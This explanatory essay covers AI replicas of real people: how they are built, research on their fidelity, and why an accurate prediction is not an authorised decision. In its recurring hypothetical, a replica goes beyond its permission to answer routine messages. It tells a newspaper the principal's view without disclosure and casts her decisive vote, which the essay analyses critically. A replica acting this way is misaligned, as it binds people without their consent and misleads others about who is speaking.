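# AI replicas of real people and the authority to decide for them

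## What an AI replica of a person is

A digital replica is an AI system that uses data about one identifiable person to answer or act as that person would. Families have made replicas of dead relatives, executives have made replicas of themselves, and social scientists have built them for more than a thousand survey respondents at a time. A replica's principal is the person in whose name it speaks or acts. A replica of someone who has died is called a deadbot or griefbot. An AI proxy is a system that takes part in a decision, such as a vote or a negotiation, in the principal's place.

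AI replicas also go by other names. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for algorithms that learn from a specific person's data and then simulate that person in new situations. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) calls such a system a generative clone while the person is alive and a generative ghost after they die. Businesses usually call it a digital twin.

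McIlroy-Young and colleagues also distinguish four roles: the target, whom the replica imitates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who communicates with it. Someone who trains a model on her past emails and uses it to answer new ones is target, creator and operator at once. With a deadbot, a relative or a company usually builds and operates the replica, and the target, being dead, can no longer object.

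### Assistants, deepfakes and replicas

A general assistant such as ChatGPT also writes letters in its user's name. But if the user tells it to decline an invitation politely, she has already decided to refuse, and the assistant supplies only the wording. A replica has to infer whether she would refuse. An assistant makes a mistake when it departs from its instructions, but a replica can make one even without instructions, by deciding differently than she would.

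A scripted deepfake may have the right face and voice, but somebody wrote its lines beforehand. McIlroy-Young and colleagues distinguish deepfakes from replicas by interaction, since a deepfake typically presents a fixed set of behaviours, while a replica produces new ones in response to whoever is talking to it. This affects who is responsible for the words, because there may be no one who chose what a replica says.

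Some products for mourners fall in between. Origo's *Már a halott szeretteinkkel is beszélgethetünk* (2026) explains that the company StoryFile films long interviews, and its software plays the clip that best fits a visitor's question. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his late father, "Fredbot", which replies only with exact quotations from the letters and other papers his father left. Systems like these cannot make up new sentences, but they can use an old sentence to answer a question the person never heard.

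The line between an assistant and a replica is not sharp. An email program that has learnt a user's phrasing from ten years of her sent mail is an assistant when she tells it what to answer, but close to a replica when she lets it predict her answer.

### How a replica is made

Making a replica starts with collecting material. Michael Bommer, a German entrepreneur with terminal colon cancer, did this himself in 2024 with an American company called Eternos. According to Origo, he recorded 300 sentences so that the system could learn his voice, and told about 150 stories about his childhood, his experiences and the advice he wanted to pass on. When he tried the replica, he first asked about a favourite childhood sports team and family holidays. He then asked about a problem at work that none of the stories covered, and the system still gave advice. The developer, Rob LoCascio, recalls that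 Bommer found this the most convincing part. LoCascio has a commercial interest in the product, but his account shows that customers are paying for answers that go beyond the recorded material.

Researchers collect data about people more systematically. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It started from fixed questions, such as "Tell me the story of your life", and made up follow-ups as it went. The transcripts averaged some 6,500 words, and the participants also filled in long surveys.

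Other replicas are built from whatever material survives. Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?* describes two firms, Silicon Intelligence and Super Brain, that work from scraps of text, photographs, audio and video. People made most of that material for other purposes, and different parts of it can show different sides of a person, as a man's letters to his bank and messages to his daughter do. The material also ends at some date, so the creator has to choose between a replica that stays fixed at that date and one that takes in later events. Morris and Brubaker warn that the second kind may become very different from the person.

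Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model starts with much information about people in general but none about the person being replicated, unless that person is famous. The builder can supply information about the person through a written profile, a searchable archive or further training.

A profile is the easiest kind of replica to build. The builder puts a description of the person in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a prompt that assigns the model the role of a survey participant, lists details such as age, religion, politics and income, and adds the participant's earlier answers where there are any. It then includes the instruction "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". This pushes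 the model towards a firm answer even where the profile contains nothing on the point, which matters much more when a replica has a vote than it does in a simulated survey.

A brief description of a person is enough to start a conversation with a replica. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 16 bereaved people to briefly describe someone they had lost, including their relationship and the person's personality and way of talking. A researcher gave each description to GPT-4 and relayed messages between it and the participant, editing the replies only lightly. Each participant talked for about twenty minutes with each of two versions, one that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about them. Participants cared more about whether the conversation felt emotionally right than whether it was factually accurate.

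A profile leaves gaps, and the model fills them with what similar people usually say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, and found that in many set-ups the answers stayed close to the population average. Since most people are near the average on most traits, a model that gives near-average answers can have a small overall error without having picked up anything individual. Adding an ordinary self-description may not help. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves predicted their survey answers no better than basic demographics did. The long interviews and the surveys were clearly better predictors, except of choices in games played for real money.

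The builder's decisions also shape the replica. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists three that earlier work had found to affect replicas: how the prompt presents the profile, whether the model reasons before it answers, and how much personal detail it receives. The study combined these options with three models to make 60 versions of a replica for each of 500 respondents to a German household survey. Two builders with the same archive can therefore produce replicas that disagree.

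A builder can show the model samples of a person's writing instead of describing the person. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models five texts by an ordinary author and asked for a new one on a set subject. The imitations were passable for emails and news articles. Imitations of blogs and forum posts, where people write more informally, tended to sound generic, and extra samples helped little. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

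Retrieval suits a large archive. The software cuts the archive into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each new question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and puts them in the prompt. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on interviews with public figures, fetching the 100 past exchanges most similar to each new question. This worked better than using 100 exchanges picked at random. Giving the model 1,000 exchanges in date order produced fewer contradictions of known facts than retrieval did, but retrieval tended to stay closer to the person's character.

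Retrieval captures what the person has already said about roughly the same subject. It offers little on subjects they never discussed, and even when the topic matches, they may no longer hold the view. One of the methods that Li and colleagues tested adds recent interviews for this kind of reason.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of the person's own words until it produces similar text without a reminder in the prompt. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did this for 30 living authors by training GPT-4o to turn plain descriptions of excerpts from each author's books into the excerpts themselves. Fine-tuning took on average 583 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as prompting did.

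Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model separately on each of 100 people and compared the results with the same model given interview extracts in its prompt. The fine-tuned models matched personality better and scored higher on multiple-choice questions about known facts, but they contradicted those facts more often, in 16.6% of answers against 13.8%. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion, which is also the usual view, that fine-tuning captures "how a personality communicates but not what they know". The paper attributes the lost detail to the model's size, so the finding may not apply to larger models. A more lasting difference is that anyone can read a written profile and delete a false line, which they can't do with a trained model.

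An AI replica can have a cloned voice and a moving face, but these are optional. In IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader*, Mary Hamilton, who leads a network of innovation centres at the consultancy Accenture, described how her replica was made. She had a full 3D scan, then recorded a few minutes of speech to capture her mannerisms and about 15 seconds of standing idle. The replica's knowledge came from case studies and documents about the centres, and her team worked separately on getting the model to answer as she would. The scan doesn't help with that, and a lifelike face is not evidence of what its owner would decide, though viewers may well treat it as evidence.

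Text replicas can also achieve a surface likeness with little data. Jenny Kidd of Cardiff University made a griefbot of herself, and in Newsbomb's *Ερευνήτρια δημιούργησε ψηφιακό αντίγραφο του εαυτού της με AI* she says that a small amount of personal data was enough to reproduce some of her habits of style. She adds that the system contradicted itself, lost track of the conversation and gave answers that did not sound like her.

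### Four uses

Suppose Ines Duarte, a retired surveyor, lives in a housing cooperative of forty households. She has made a replica of herself from ten years of email, a long interview and some voice recordings, and she lets it answer routine messages. She goes walking in the mountains for a week, where she can't be reached by phone. The cooperative is about to vote on selling its courtyard to a developer, and the replica receives four requests while she is away.

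On Monday Ines's granddaughter asks the replica to tell the story of the year the courtyard flooded the way Ines tells it. The replica imitates Ines, as a typical deadbot imitates the person it is based on. If it gets the year wrong, the story is only slightly worse, but Morris and Brubaker point out that a plausible falsehood from a replica can tarnish the person's memory and hurt those who believe it.

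On Tuesday the chair of the cooperative, who is trying to estimate the result of the vote, asks the replica how Ines would probably vote. It answers that she would vote against, because the ground lease has nine years to run. The chair can weigh this prediction with whatever else he knows about her, or wait and ask her on Sunday. Park and colleagues' simulated survey respondents also predict what people would say. So would a model of a job interviewer that an applicant uses for practice, a case that McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine. A prediction can be right without the person's permission, although she may have good reason to mind that somebody made it.

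A local newspaper writes on Wednesday to ask Ines for a comment, and the replica replies over her name that she opposes the sale. The replica is now speaking for her. As far as the reporter can tell, the statement is hers, and he will print it that way. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) expected that many people would let models of themselves handle their email and texts, and would soon be able to send one to a meeting. At the time, there were few norms about telling the other people involved that they were dealing with a model.

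On Thursday the chair asks the replica to cast Ines's vote. It votes no, the sale fails by one vote, and forty households keep their courtyard and go without the money. A replica decides when its output changes what Ines or other people must or may do, as this vote does. Signing a contract and consenting to an operation are also decisions. Some of the help with managing an estate that a University of Colorado Boulder article (2025) foresees "AI ghosts" providing might count too. Some replicas of living people already have the power to decide. Mark Thomas, who runs a consulting firm, told IT Brew that his own replica has "decision rights" and must refer anything above a set threshold to a human. He also said that such replicas were not ready to deal directly with clients and employees, so an owner may let a replica decide some things before trusting it to talk to other people.

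The replica received no new information about Ines between Tuesday and Thursday. It had the same old emails about the lease, and it may have produced the same sentence each time. But how much other people could do based on its output changed.

One question is when a replica's output counts as the principal's own decision. This depends partly on fidelity, meaning how closely the replica's answers match those the principal gives or would give. It also depends on authorisation, the principal's act of granting power to decide in her name within a stated scope. Ines had let the replica answer routine messages, but a vote on the courtyard is not routine, so even a perfect guess at her vote lacked her authorisation. If she had handed over her vote before leaving and then changed her mind on the mountain, the replica would have cast an authorised vote that she no longer agreed with.

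The other question is who can correct a replica or end its authority. Correction means changing its output, its record of the person or the model itself so that it represents her correctly. Revocation means ending its authority to act, whether or not anyone deletes it. Ines can do both on Sunday, but by then the newspaper will have gone to print and the cooperative will have counted the votes. If she had a stroke on the mountain, someone else would have to do it, and her daughter, the cooperative and the company that hosts the model might each claim the right to. If she died there, the replica would become a deadbot and keep answering her email until someone with the standing to stop it did so.

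## How closely replicas match the people they copy

When the chair asked Ines's replica how she would vote, he could not tell whether its answer was right. Researchers can check a replica's answers because they withhold some of the person's answers when they build it, then ask it the same questions and compare. How accurate the replica appears depends heavily on how they score it. For example, the best-known figure in the field, 85%, is not the share of answers that a replica got right.

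### Measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the replica gives the same answer as the person. This suits questions with a few fixed options. On rating scales, researchers often give partial credit by dividing the distance between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If Ines rates a proposal 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her replica says 6, the distance is 1 out of a possible 6, so the replica scores 0.83. Partial credit makes scores look high. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), random answers scored 0.629 by this method.

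People also disagree with themselves. Participants who take the same survey twice, two weeks apart, typically change about a fifth of their answers, because they misread something, had no firm view to begin with, or have thought again. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

normalised accuracy = (replica's rate of agreement with the person) ÷ (person's rate of agreement with their own earlier answers)

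Suppose the replica matches 69 of Ines's 100 answers, and Ines repeats 81 of them when asked again. The normalised accuracy is 69 ÷ 81, or 0.85, although the replica got 31 answers wrong. If the replica matches only 50 answers and Ines repeats 59, the ratio is still 0.85, although half the replica's answers are wrong. The ratio can also exceed 1. If Ines repeats 59 answers and the replica matches 65, the ratio is 1.10, but this doesn't mean the replica is more like Ines than she is.

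The division makes sense for a social scientist who wants to know how much of the predictable part of people's answers a model has captured, but less sense when a replica acts for someone. If Ines changes her answer the second time, the new answer is still hers, whereas a replica that answers differently from her has misrepresented her, even if her own answers vary.

A replica built without any information about the individual can also score well on both measures. Suppose the cooperative asks its 40 households whether to repaint the stairwell, and 32 say yes. A program that predicts yes for everybody is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about all eight households that said no.

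A fair test measures how much a replica improves on a baseline, which is a prediction made without detailed personal data. The baseline may be the most common answer, or a model's prediction from demographics alone, such as age, sex, education and income. In politics, it may be the party line. In Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), fine-tuned models predicted Brazilians' individual policy choices better than the party line did.

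Correlation across individuals measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question also have the replicas that gave higher answers. It is 1 when the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 when they are unrelated. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from accuracy with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Replicas given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while replicas given full personal data might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the second set puts the two people in the right order. That may be enough for a company looking for its most likely customers, but it doesn't help someone whose replica has accepted an offer she would have refused.

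Some papers instead report a correlation within each person, which compares the replica's pattern of answers over many questions with the person's own. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of correlation and calls this one a participant-profile correlation. A replica can score well on it by giving the answers nearly everyone would give, since most people put honesty above flattery and a pay rise above a pay cut. Peng and colleagues point out that the early, encouraging correlations were of this kind.

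### How much personal data adds

The 85% figure comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of the study built on two-hour interviews. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into the prompt and asked the model 177 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the same questions after their interviews and again two weeks later. The replicas matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, the participants repeated 81.25% of their own, and the ratio of the two averaged 0.85. Replicas that had only demographics reached a ratio of 0.71. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports the 0.85 ratio correctly, but readers could easily take it to mean that 85% of the answers were right.

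The interviews were private, so other researchers could not check the result. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public data set that makes such checks possible. The team asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and much else over several weeks. They held back 88 of the questions, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgement, and asked those again in a final round. The replicas scored 71.72% for accuracy, and the participants scored 81.72% for consistency with their own earlier answers, a ratio of about 0.88.

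That looks slightly better than 0.85, but the scoring gave partial credit, and random guessing scored 59.17%. Dividing by the same 81.72% gives random guessing a normalised accuracy of 0.72. The replicas scored a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. The study did not test how accurate predictions from demographics alone would have been.

Many of the same researchers then ran a harder test. Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation, with 164 outcomes in all. Replicas given each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a model given no information about them scored 0.734.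 The full data did raise the correlation across individuals, from 0.145 with demographics alone to about 0.20, but that is still weak.

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best set-up reached an accuracy of only 0.752 and a correlation of only 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical program on real answers to the new questions from up to 650 other participants, an advantage that the replicas lacked. Even with everyone's full personal data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that 500 survey answers contain limited information about how someone will respond to something unfamiliar. If so, a better language model won't help much.

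Peng and colleagues also questioned how much the interviews in the original study overlapped with the questions used to test the replicas. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 that were too similar. They also switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and added replicas that combined the interview with the person's other survey answers. On the remaining 150 questions, always giving the most common answer scored 59.3%, and replicas based on demographics did only slightly better, at 60.4%. Replicas based on the interview alone scored 69.4%, and those that combined the interview and survey scored 72.8%. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

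The combined replicas closed about two thirds of the gap between always giving the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, a substantial gain from personal data. The normalised figures are less informative here, because always giving the most common answer already scores 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the combined replicas. The interview-only score barely changed between GPT-4o and a much stronger model, but the comparison is rough because the questions also changed. Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They report that the data collection came before the company was founded, and the revisions came after. The combined replicas were not in their preregistered plan.

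Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found a much smaller gain on a panel of Dutch households. They built replicas from answers given before 2023 and tested them on the same people's later answers. In one test, they used people's answers to one-off surveys to predict their answers to the panel's regular questions on health, work, politics and family. A model with no personal information matched 47.8% of these answers, and the best replica matched 53.6%. The improvement was larger, from 0.306 to 0.444, on a score that penalises falling back on the most common answer.

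| Test | Scoring | No personal data | Demographics or background only | Rich personal data | Person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | Partial credit | 59.2% (random guess) | — | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Partial credit | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% | — |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 revision | Exact match | 59.3% (commonest answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
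| Jia and colleagues, regular questions | Exact match | 47.8% | 51.5% | 53.6% | — |

The rows differ in their questions and scoring, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Personal data added twelve points over demographics in one study and next to nothing in another, probably because the studies differed in how closely the test questions resembled what the replica had already seen. Park and colleagues' combined replicas could see a participant's answers to other questions from the same survey, and they suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because the two are similar kinds of data. Peng and colleagues used new material, and Jia and colleagues predicted answers to one kind of survey from answers to another.

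If that is right, a replica's fidelity varies with the question, and its score on one set of questions is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Ines wrote about the ground lease for years, so her replica may do well on the lease, but it could do much worse on whether the cooperative should sue its architect. *Synthetic Personalities* calls every such replica a lossy representation, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. An owner would need to know which parts are missing, and an average score doesn't show that.

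### Errors that matter when a replica has authority

Replicas tend to err towards whatever the underlying model would have said anyway, which makes their mistakes harder to notice than random ones would be. Peng and colleagues describe the model as starting with a general expectation of how people answer, which the personal data don't shift far enough. In 154 of their 164 outcomes, the replicas' answers varied less than the participants' did. On average, a replica with full personal data was closer to the model with no personal data than to the person it was supposed to copy.

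*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* includes a simple check for whether replicas pull everyone's answers towards the middle. The check subtracts the person's answer from the replica's and looks at how the difference changes as the person's answer rises. If replicas do make this error, their answers will be too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high ones.

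Rich data can make replicas' answers less generic. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues compared replicas of 200 participants with a model that had no information about them. Replicas with only demographics agreed with that generic model 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Replicas with interviews and surveys agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Across the whole sample, though, these replicas' answers still varied less than people's did.

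A model's default answers also favor particular opinions. The answers from Peng and colleagues' replicas showed more trust in other people than the participants' did, less concern about algorithmic hiring, and more willingness to pay tax for healthcare. In Toubia and colleagues' data, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74.1% of the replicas opposed them. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean with the newer model, so the direction of the error probably depends on which model a company uses. If a supplier switches models, an owner's replica might therefore give different opinions even though she hasn't changed. She may not notice, because default answers sound reasonable.

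Jia and colleagues found that replicas were most accurate on questions where most people agree and for people whose answers follow a common pattern, and least accurate for people whose answers follow a rare one. Peng and colleagues' replicas were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' revision, the accuracy gaps by education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people in those groups repeated their own answers, so this problem may shrink with better data. Accuracy for people with unusual views still matters, since people often give another person or system the power to act for them because they want something that others would not choose for them.

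Replicas can be badly wrong on serious matters, as a vaccine question in Twin-2K-500 shows. Toubia and colleagues asked participants to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the replicas did, so the replicas were wrong about at least nine in ten of the people who refused. Toubia and colleagues suspect that the models' answers reflect more trust in doctors than people have, or that the models represent views poorly on a subject as divisive as vaccination.

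The same replicas scored about 72% on average. An average counts every question equally, and most questions a replica handles in daily use are easy. Suppose Ines's replica answers 100 requests, getting the 95 about keys, parcels and meeting times right and the five about money and her health wrong. Its agreement rate would be 95%, but she could not trust it with important decisions.

Multiple-choice tests also can't reveal a wrong reason behind a right answer. Ines's replica gave the ground lease as her reason for opposing the sale. She might vote against it, but because she distrusts this developer. The test would still count the prediction as correct. But if the cooperative extends the lease, the replica may switch to supporting the sale while Ines still opposes it, and if another developer makes an offer, Ines may support the sale while the replica still opposes it. Anyone who tries to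 persuade Ines by answering the replica's argument would also be addressing the wrong objection.

It is hard to say how often replicas invent reasons, because tests of fidelity mostly check their answers. Park and colleagues used a model to review interviews with 200 participants. By the model's estimate, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the other half, the replica had to rely largely on its underlying model's assumptions about people in general. Any reason it gave for those answers would have to come from the same assumptions.

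Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *HABERMOLT*. They built a public platform where AI agents give opinions on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions from those notes without asking the user again. In one discussion, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", though nearly all of those agents had substantial notes about their users. Across the platform, opinions written from notes were more alike than those written after an interview about the specific topic, and longer notes did not make them more distinctive. Low and colleagues caution that diversity is an imperfect sign of faithfulness, since users of one platform may think alike. Still, 36 people writing for themselves would be unlikely to open with the same phrase.

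### Survey answers and real decisions

Most of these tests compare what a replica says with what a person says. Refusing a vaccine in a hypothetical question doesn't put anyone at risk of flu. If replicas are to make decisions, it matters more whether they match what people do when there is something to gain or lose.

In Park and colleagues' study, participants played five economic games in which their choices affected a bonus of up to ten dollars. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger, and in the public goods game each player decides how much to put into a common pot. The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the replicas' average error. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. In the 2026 revision, replicas given only demographics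 had an error of 0.27, and those given both interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28.

The extra personal data gave no advantage. The replicas' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most, a tendency researchers call hyper-rationality. Peng and colleagues and Toubia and colleagues saw something similar without money at stake. In one of Toubia and colleagues' tasks, the replicas always picked the statistically best strategy, which only about 30% of people did. A replica that is more sensible than its owner might make a good adviser, but it does not choose as she would.

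Fine-tuning a model on the participants' actual choices reduced the error in the games to 0.24, the lowest of any method. The model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, like the program that predicts yes for every household in the stairwell vote.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. A woman may sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep most of the ten dollars, but her replica is based only on her description. Peng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their replicas tracked people less well on questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others.

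Playing a game for ten dollars is very different from deciding whether to sell a courtyard, and people may behave differently when a decision affects their home or their neighbours. Park and colleagues propose adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, to what they say about themselves. For Ines, the nearest equivalent would be her votes at past meetings of the cooperative. Those votes were on real decisions, but ten years of meetings may have produced only a few dozen, perhaps none about selling land.

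## Why an accurate prediction is not yet a decision

Even if better data made Ines's replica right every time, its vote on the courtyard might still not be hers. The case for counting it is simple:

1. A person's decision deserves respect because it is what she would choose.
2. A good replica outputs what she would choose.
3. So a good replica's output deserves the same respect as her decision.

This prediction argument has some appeal. If the chair counts the no vote from Ines's replica, and Ines comes home on Sunday and says she would have voted no, it is hard to see what she has lost.

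### A perfect replica and a mediocre proxy

Suppose a stranger collects everything Ines has written online and, without her knowledge, uses it to build a perfectly accurate replica of her. On Thursday he has the replica send the chair a vote against the sale. Suppose instead that Ines signed a form before she left, appointing her neighbour Tomas to vote on her behalf. Tomas is a mediocre judge of what she thinks. He listens to the debate, concludes that she would like the money, and votes for the sale.

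Suppose Ines appoints Tomas to vote for her in a cooperative, and he votes yes. A stranger, without her permission, submits a no vote from a replica of her. Ines would have voted no, but the cooperative should still count Tomas's vote and throw out the replica's. She may be furious with Tomas and never appoint him again, but she can't tell the other households that his vote has nothing to do with her, because she appointed him. She can object to the replica's vote even though it matches what she wanted, because she never authorized the stranger to cast it.

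Even if everyone knew that the stranger's replica was perfect, he could still send in her vote at some meetings and hold it back at others. Every vote would be accurate, but he would be deciding when she took part. So a defender of the argument can't dismiss the problem as a matter of convenience by pointing out that the chair can check a signature but not a replica's accuracy.

### What the argument assumes

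One reason to respect people's choices is that they usually know better than others what suits them, and an accurate prediction of what they would choose can be just as good a guide. Another is that some choices are theirs to make, however accurately someone else can predict them. A financial adviser may know better than Ines which investments she will be glad of in ten years, but he still needs her permission to move her savings. Predictions matter more when a person can no longer choose. Doctors and relatives then often ask what the person would have wanted, a standard called substituted judgement.

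The claim that a good replica outputs what Ines would choose has a different problem, because people's choices depend on the circumstances. Peng and colleagues tested the attraction effect, in which people come to prefer an option when a similar but worse one appears beside it. The human participants showed the effect but their replicas did not, and the replicas predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices correctly. A replica would therefore need information about how the chair will word the motion and what alternatives he will offer. It would also need information about what the neighbours will say at the meeting, because Ines may not have made up her mind before she hears them.

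A prediction can also change the choice it is about. In the experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), some people gave up a guaranteed reward because they believed an AI system had predicted what they would do. The prediction was supposedly fixed in advance, so taking the reward could not have affected it. In fact, no system had predicted anything. If Ines heard on Wednesday that her replica was going to vote no, she might settle on no for that reason, and the replica would then be right partly because its prediction had influenced her.

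Better replicas may overcome some of these problems, but the conclusion still wouldn't follow, because "respect" for an output can mean two things. The chair can take the output as good evidence of what Ines thinks, or he can treat it as settling how she votes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) draws a similar distinction for procedures in general. It calls whatever procedure actually selects an outcome an "operative decision locus", which doesn't imply that the procedure has a right to decide or that anyone agreed to its use. If the chair's software counts the replica's vote, the replica has decided only in this factual sense.

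### Decisions as acts

When Ines promises to water a neighbour's plants, she takes on a duty. When she consents to an operation, the surgeon may do something that would otherwise be an assault. When she waives a debt, the debtor no longer has to pay. Philosophers call the ability to change what someone owes or may do, through an act intended to change it, a normative power. *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (2020) refers to the "moral magic" of consent, and gives the example of a documentary subject whose agreement makes it permissible to gather information about her.

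Being ready to make a promise or waive a debt is not the same as doing it. Ines would have promised to water her neighbour's plants if he had asked. He didn't ask, so if the plants die, she hasn't broken a promise. She would also have waived a debt if she had known that the debtor was ill, but until she waives it, the debtor still owes her the money.

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* offers an explanation of why the act of deciding matters. Some rules create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess do. Two people who had never heard of chess might happen to move the pieces as in a legal game, but they would not be playing chess, because that requires following the rules on purpose. Similarly, a judge sentences a defendant by pronouncing the sentence in the right circumstances, so a program that correctly predicted all her sentences would not have sentenced anybody.

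We have a good reason to want promises and votes to work like this. If an accurate prediction were enough to bind Ines, she would be bound as soon as her choice became predictable, perhaps before she had thought about it. She could not delay a decision, hold out for a better offer or wait to hear from her daughter. Anyone with a good enough model of her could create obligations for her whenever they wanted.

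Silence can count as consent, for example when a club treats it as agreement to a new rule, but only if the members know about the proposal, know how the club will interpret their silence, and have a chance to speak up. Under those conditions, staying silent is an act, so the members have not consented by doing nothing. Ines, on her mountain, doesn't know that anyone is asking, so she has not stayed silent in this sense.

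An act of this kind can come well before the decision it supports. In Ludwig's example, a homeowner who is abroad gives another person a power of attorney. When that person signs the papers, the owner counts as having sold the house, even if he is doing nothing at the time. A principal may be asleep, unconscious or even dead when a spokesperson delivers his message, because he did his part by appointing her. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes the common-law definition of agency, under which the principal must likewise show assent and has a right of control. Ines did her part when she signed the form for Tomas, but she did nothing comparable for the stranger.

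### Authorising a representative and resembling one

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based his account of representation on this earlier act. Chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, starts from the theatre, where the Latin word *persona* meant a disguise or mask. An actor speaks or acts in someone's name, and the author is the person who "owns" those words and actions. An agreement the actor makes with the author's authority binds the author as if he had made it himself, though only "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". If Tomas had also signed a contract with the developer, Ines would not have been its author.

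In this account, a representative's authority does not depend on his likeness to what he represents. Hobbes says that a rector or overseer can represent a hospital or a bridge. His authority has to come from the people who own or govern it, because a hospital or bridge cannot authorise him. Children and people who have lost the use of reason cannot be authors either. A guardian may act for them, but even if he knows exactly what they want, they count as authors of his actions only if they later gain or recover their reason and judge those actions reasonable.

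Hobbes also says that anyone who makes an agreement with an actor without knowing the actor's authority does so at his own risk, and that if the authority is feigned, the agreement binds only the actor. This rule works when the actor is a person who can pay compensation. A replica has no money and cannot keep a promise, so the obvious person to hold responsible for the stranger's replica is the stranger.

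The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated authorisation from resemblance more explicitly in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises her four views of representation. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their position and how constituents can hold them to account. Descriptive representation concerns how closely representatives resemble their constituents. Symbolic representation depends on whether constituents accept a representative as standing for them, and substantive representation on whether the representative advances their interests. A perfect replica is an extreme case of descriptive representation. The fidelity tests in the previous section measure only this resemblance, so they cannot show whether anyone appointed the replica.

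Pitkin's scheme also shows that authorisation sets no standard for how well a representative does the job. On the formalistic view, Tomas could ignore everything he knows about Ines and still hold his position. Fidelity is a duty that comes with the appointment, and Tomas performed it badly. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that an AI system acting as a representative, unlike one that is only a tool, must be faithful to how its client would act.

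Accountability is harder to transfer to a machine. According to the encyclopedia, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two forms of it, punishing a representative for doing badly and having him explain what he did and why. She argues that people can do less policing if they choose a representative who already wants what they want. This is probably the most favourable way to think about a replica, since its builder is trying to make it want what the principal wants. But Mansbridge's approach still relies on honest explanations. If the replica made up a reason, Ines could not use it to check whether she and the replica still agreed.

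### Proxy assertion by machines

On Wednesday the replica told a newspaper that Ines opposed the sale. Speaking for someone in this way is called proxy assertion, and in Ludwig's account it has two requirements. The principal must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know whom the principal has chosen. Ines had authorised only routine messages, and the reporter didn't know a replica was involved.

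A human spokesperson who says "I" usually means herself, as Ludwig points out, so she has to say "the president believes" when she speaks for the president. When a replica of Ines says "I oppose the sale", "I" is supposed to mean Ines. The audience loses the usual sign that someone else chose the words, so it needs to learn that fact another way.

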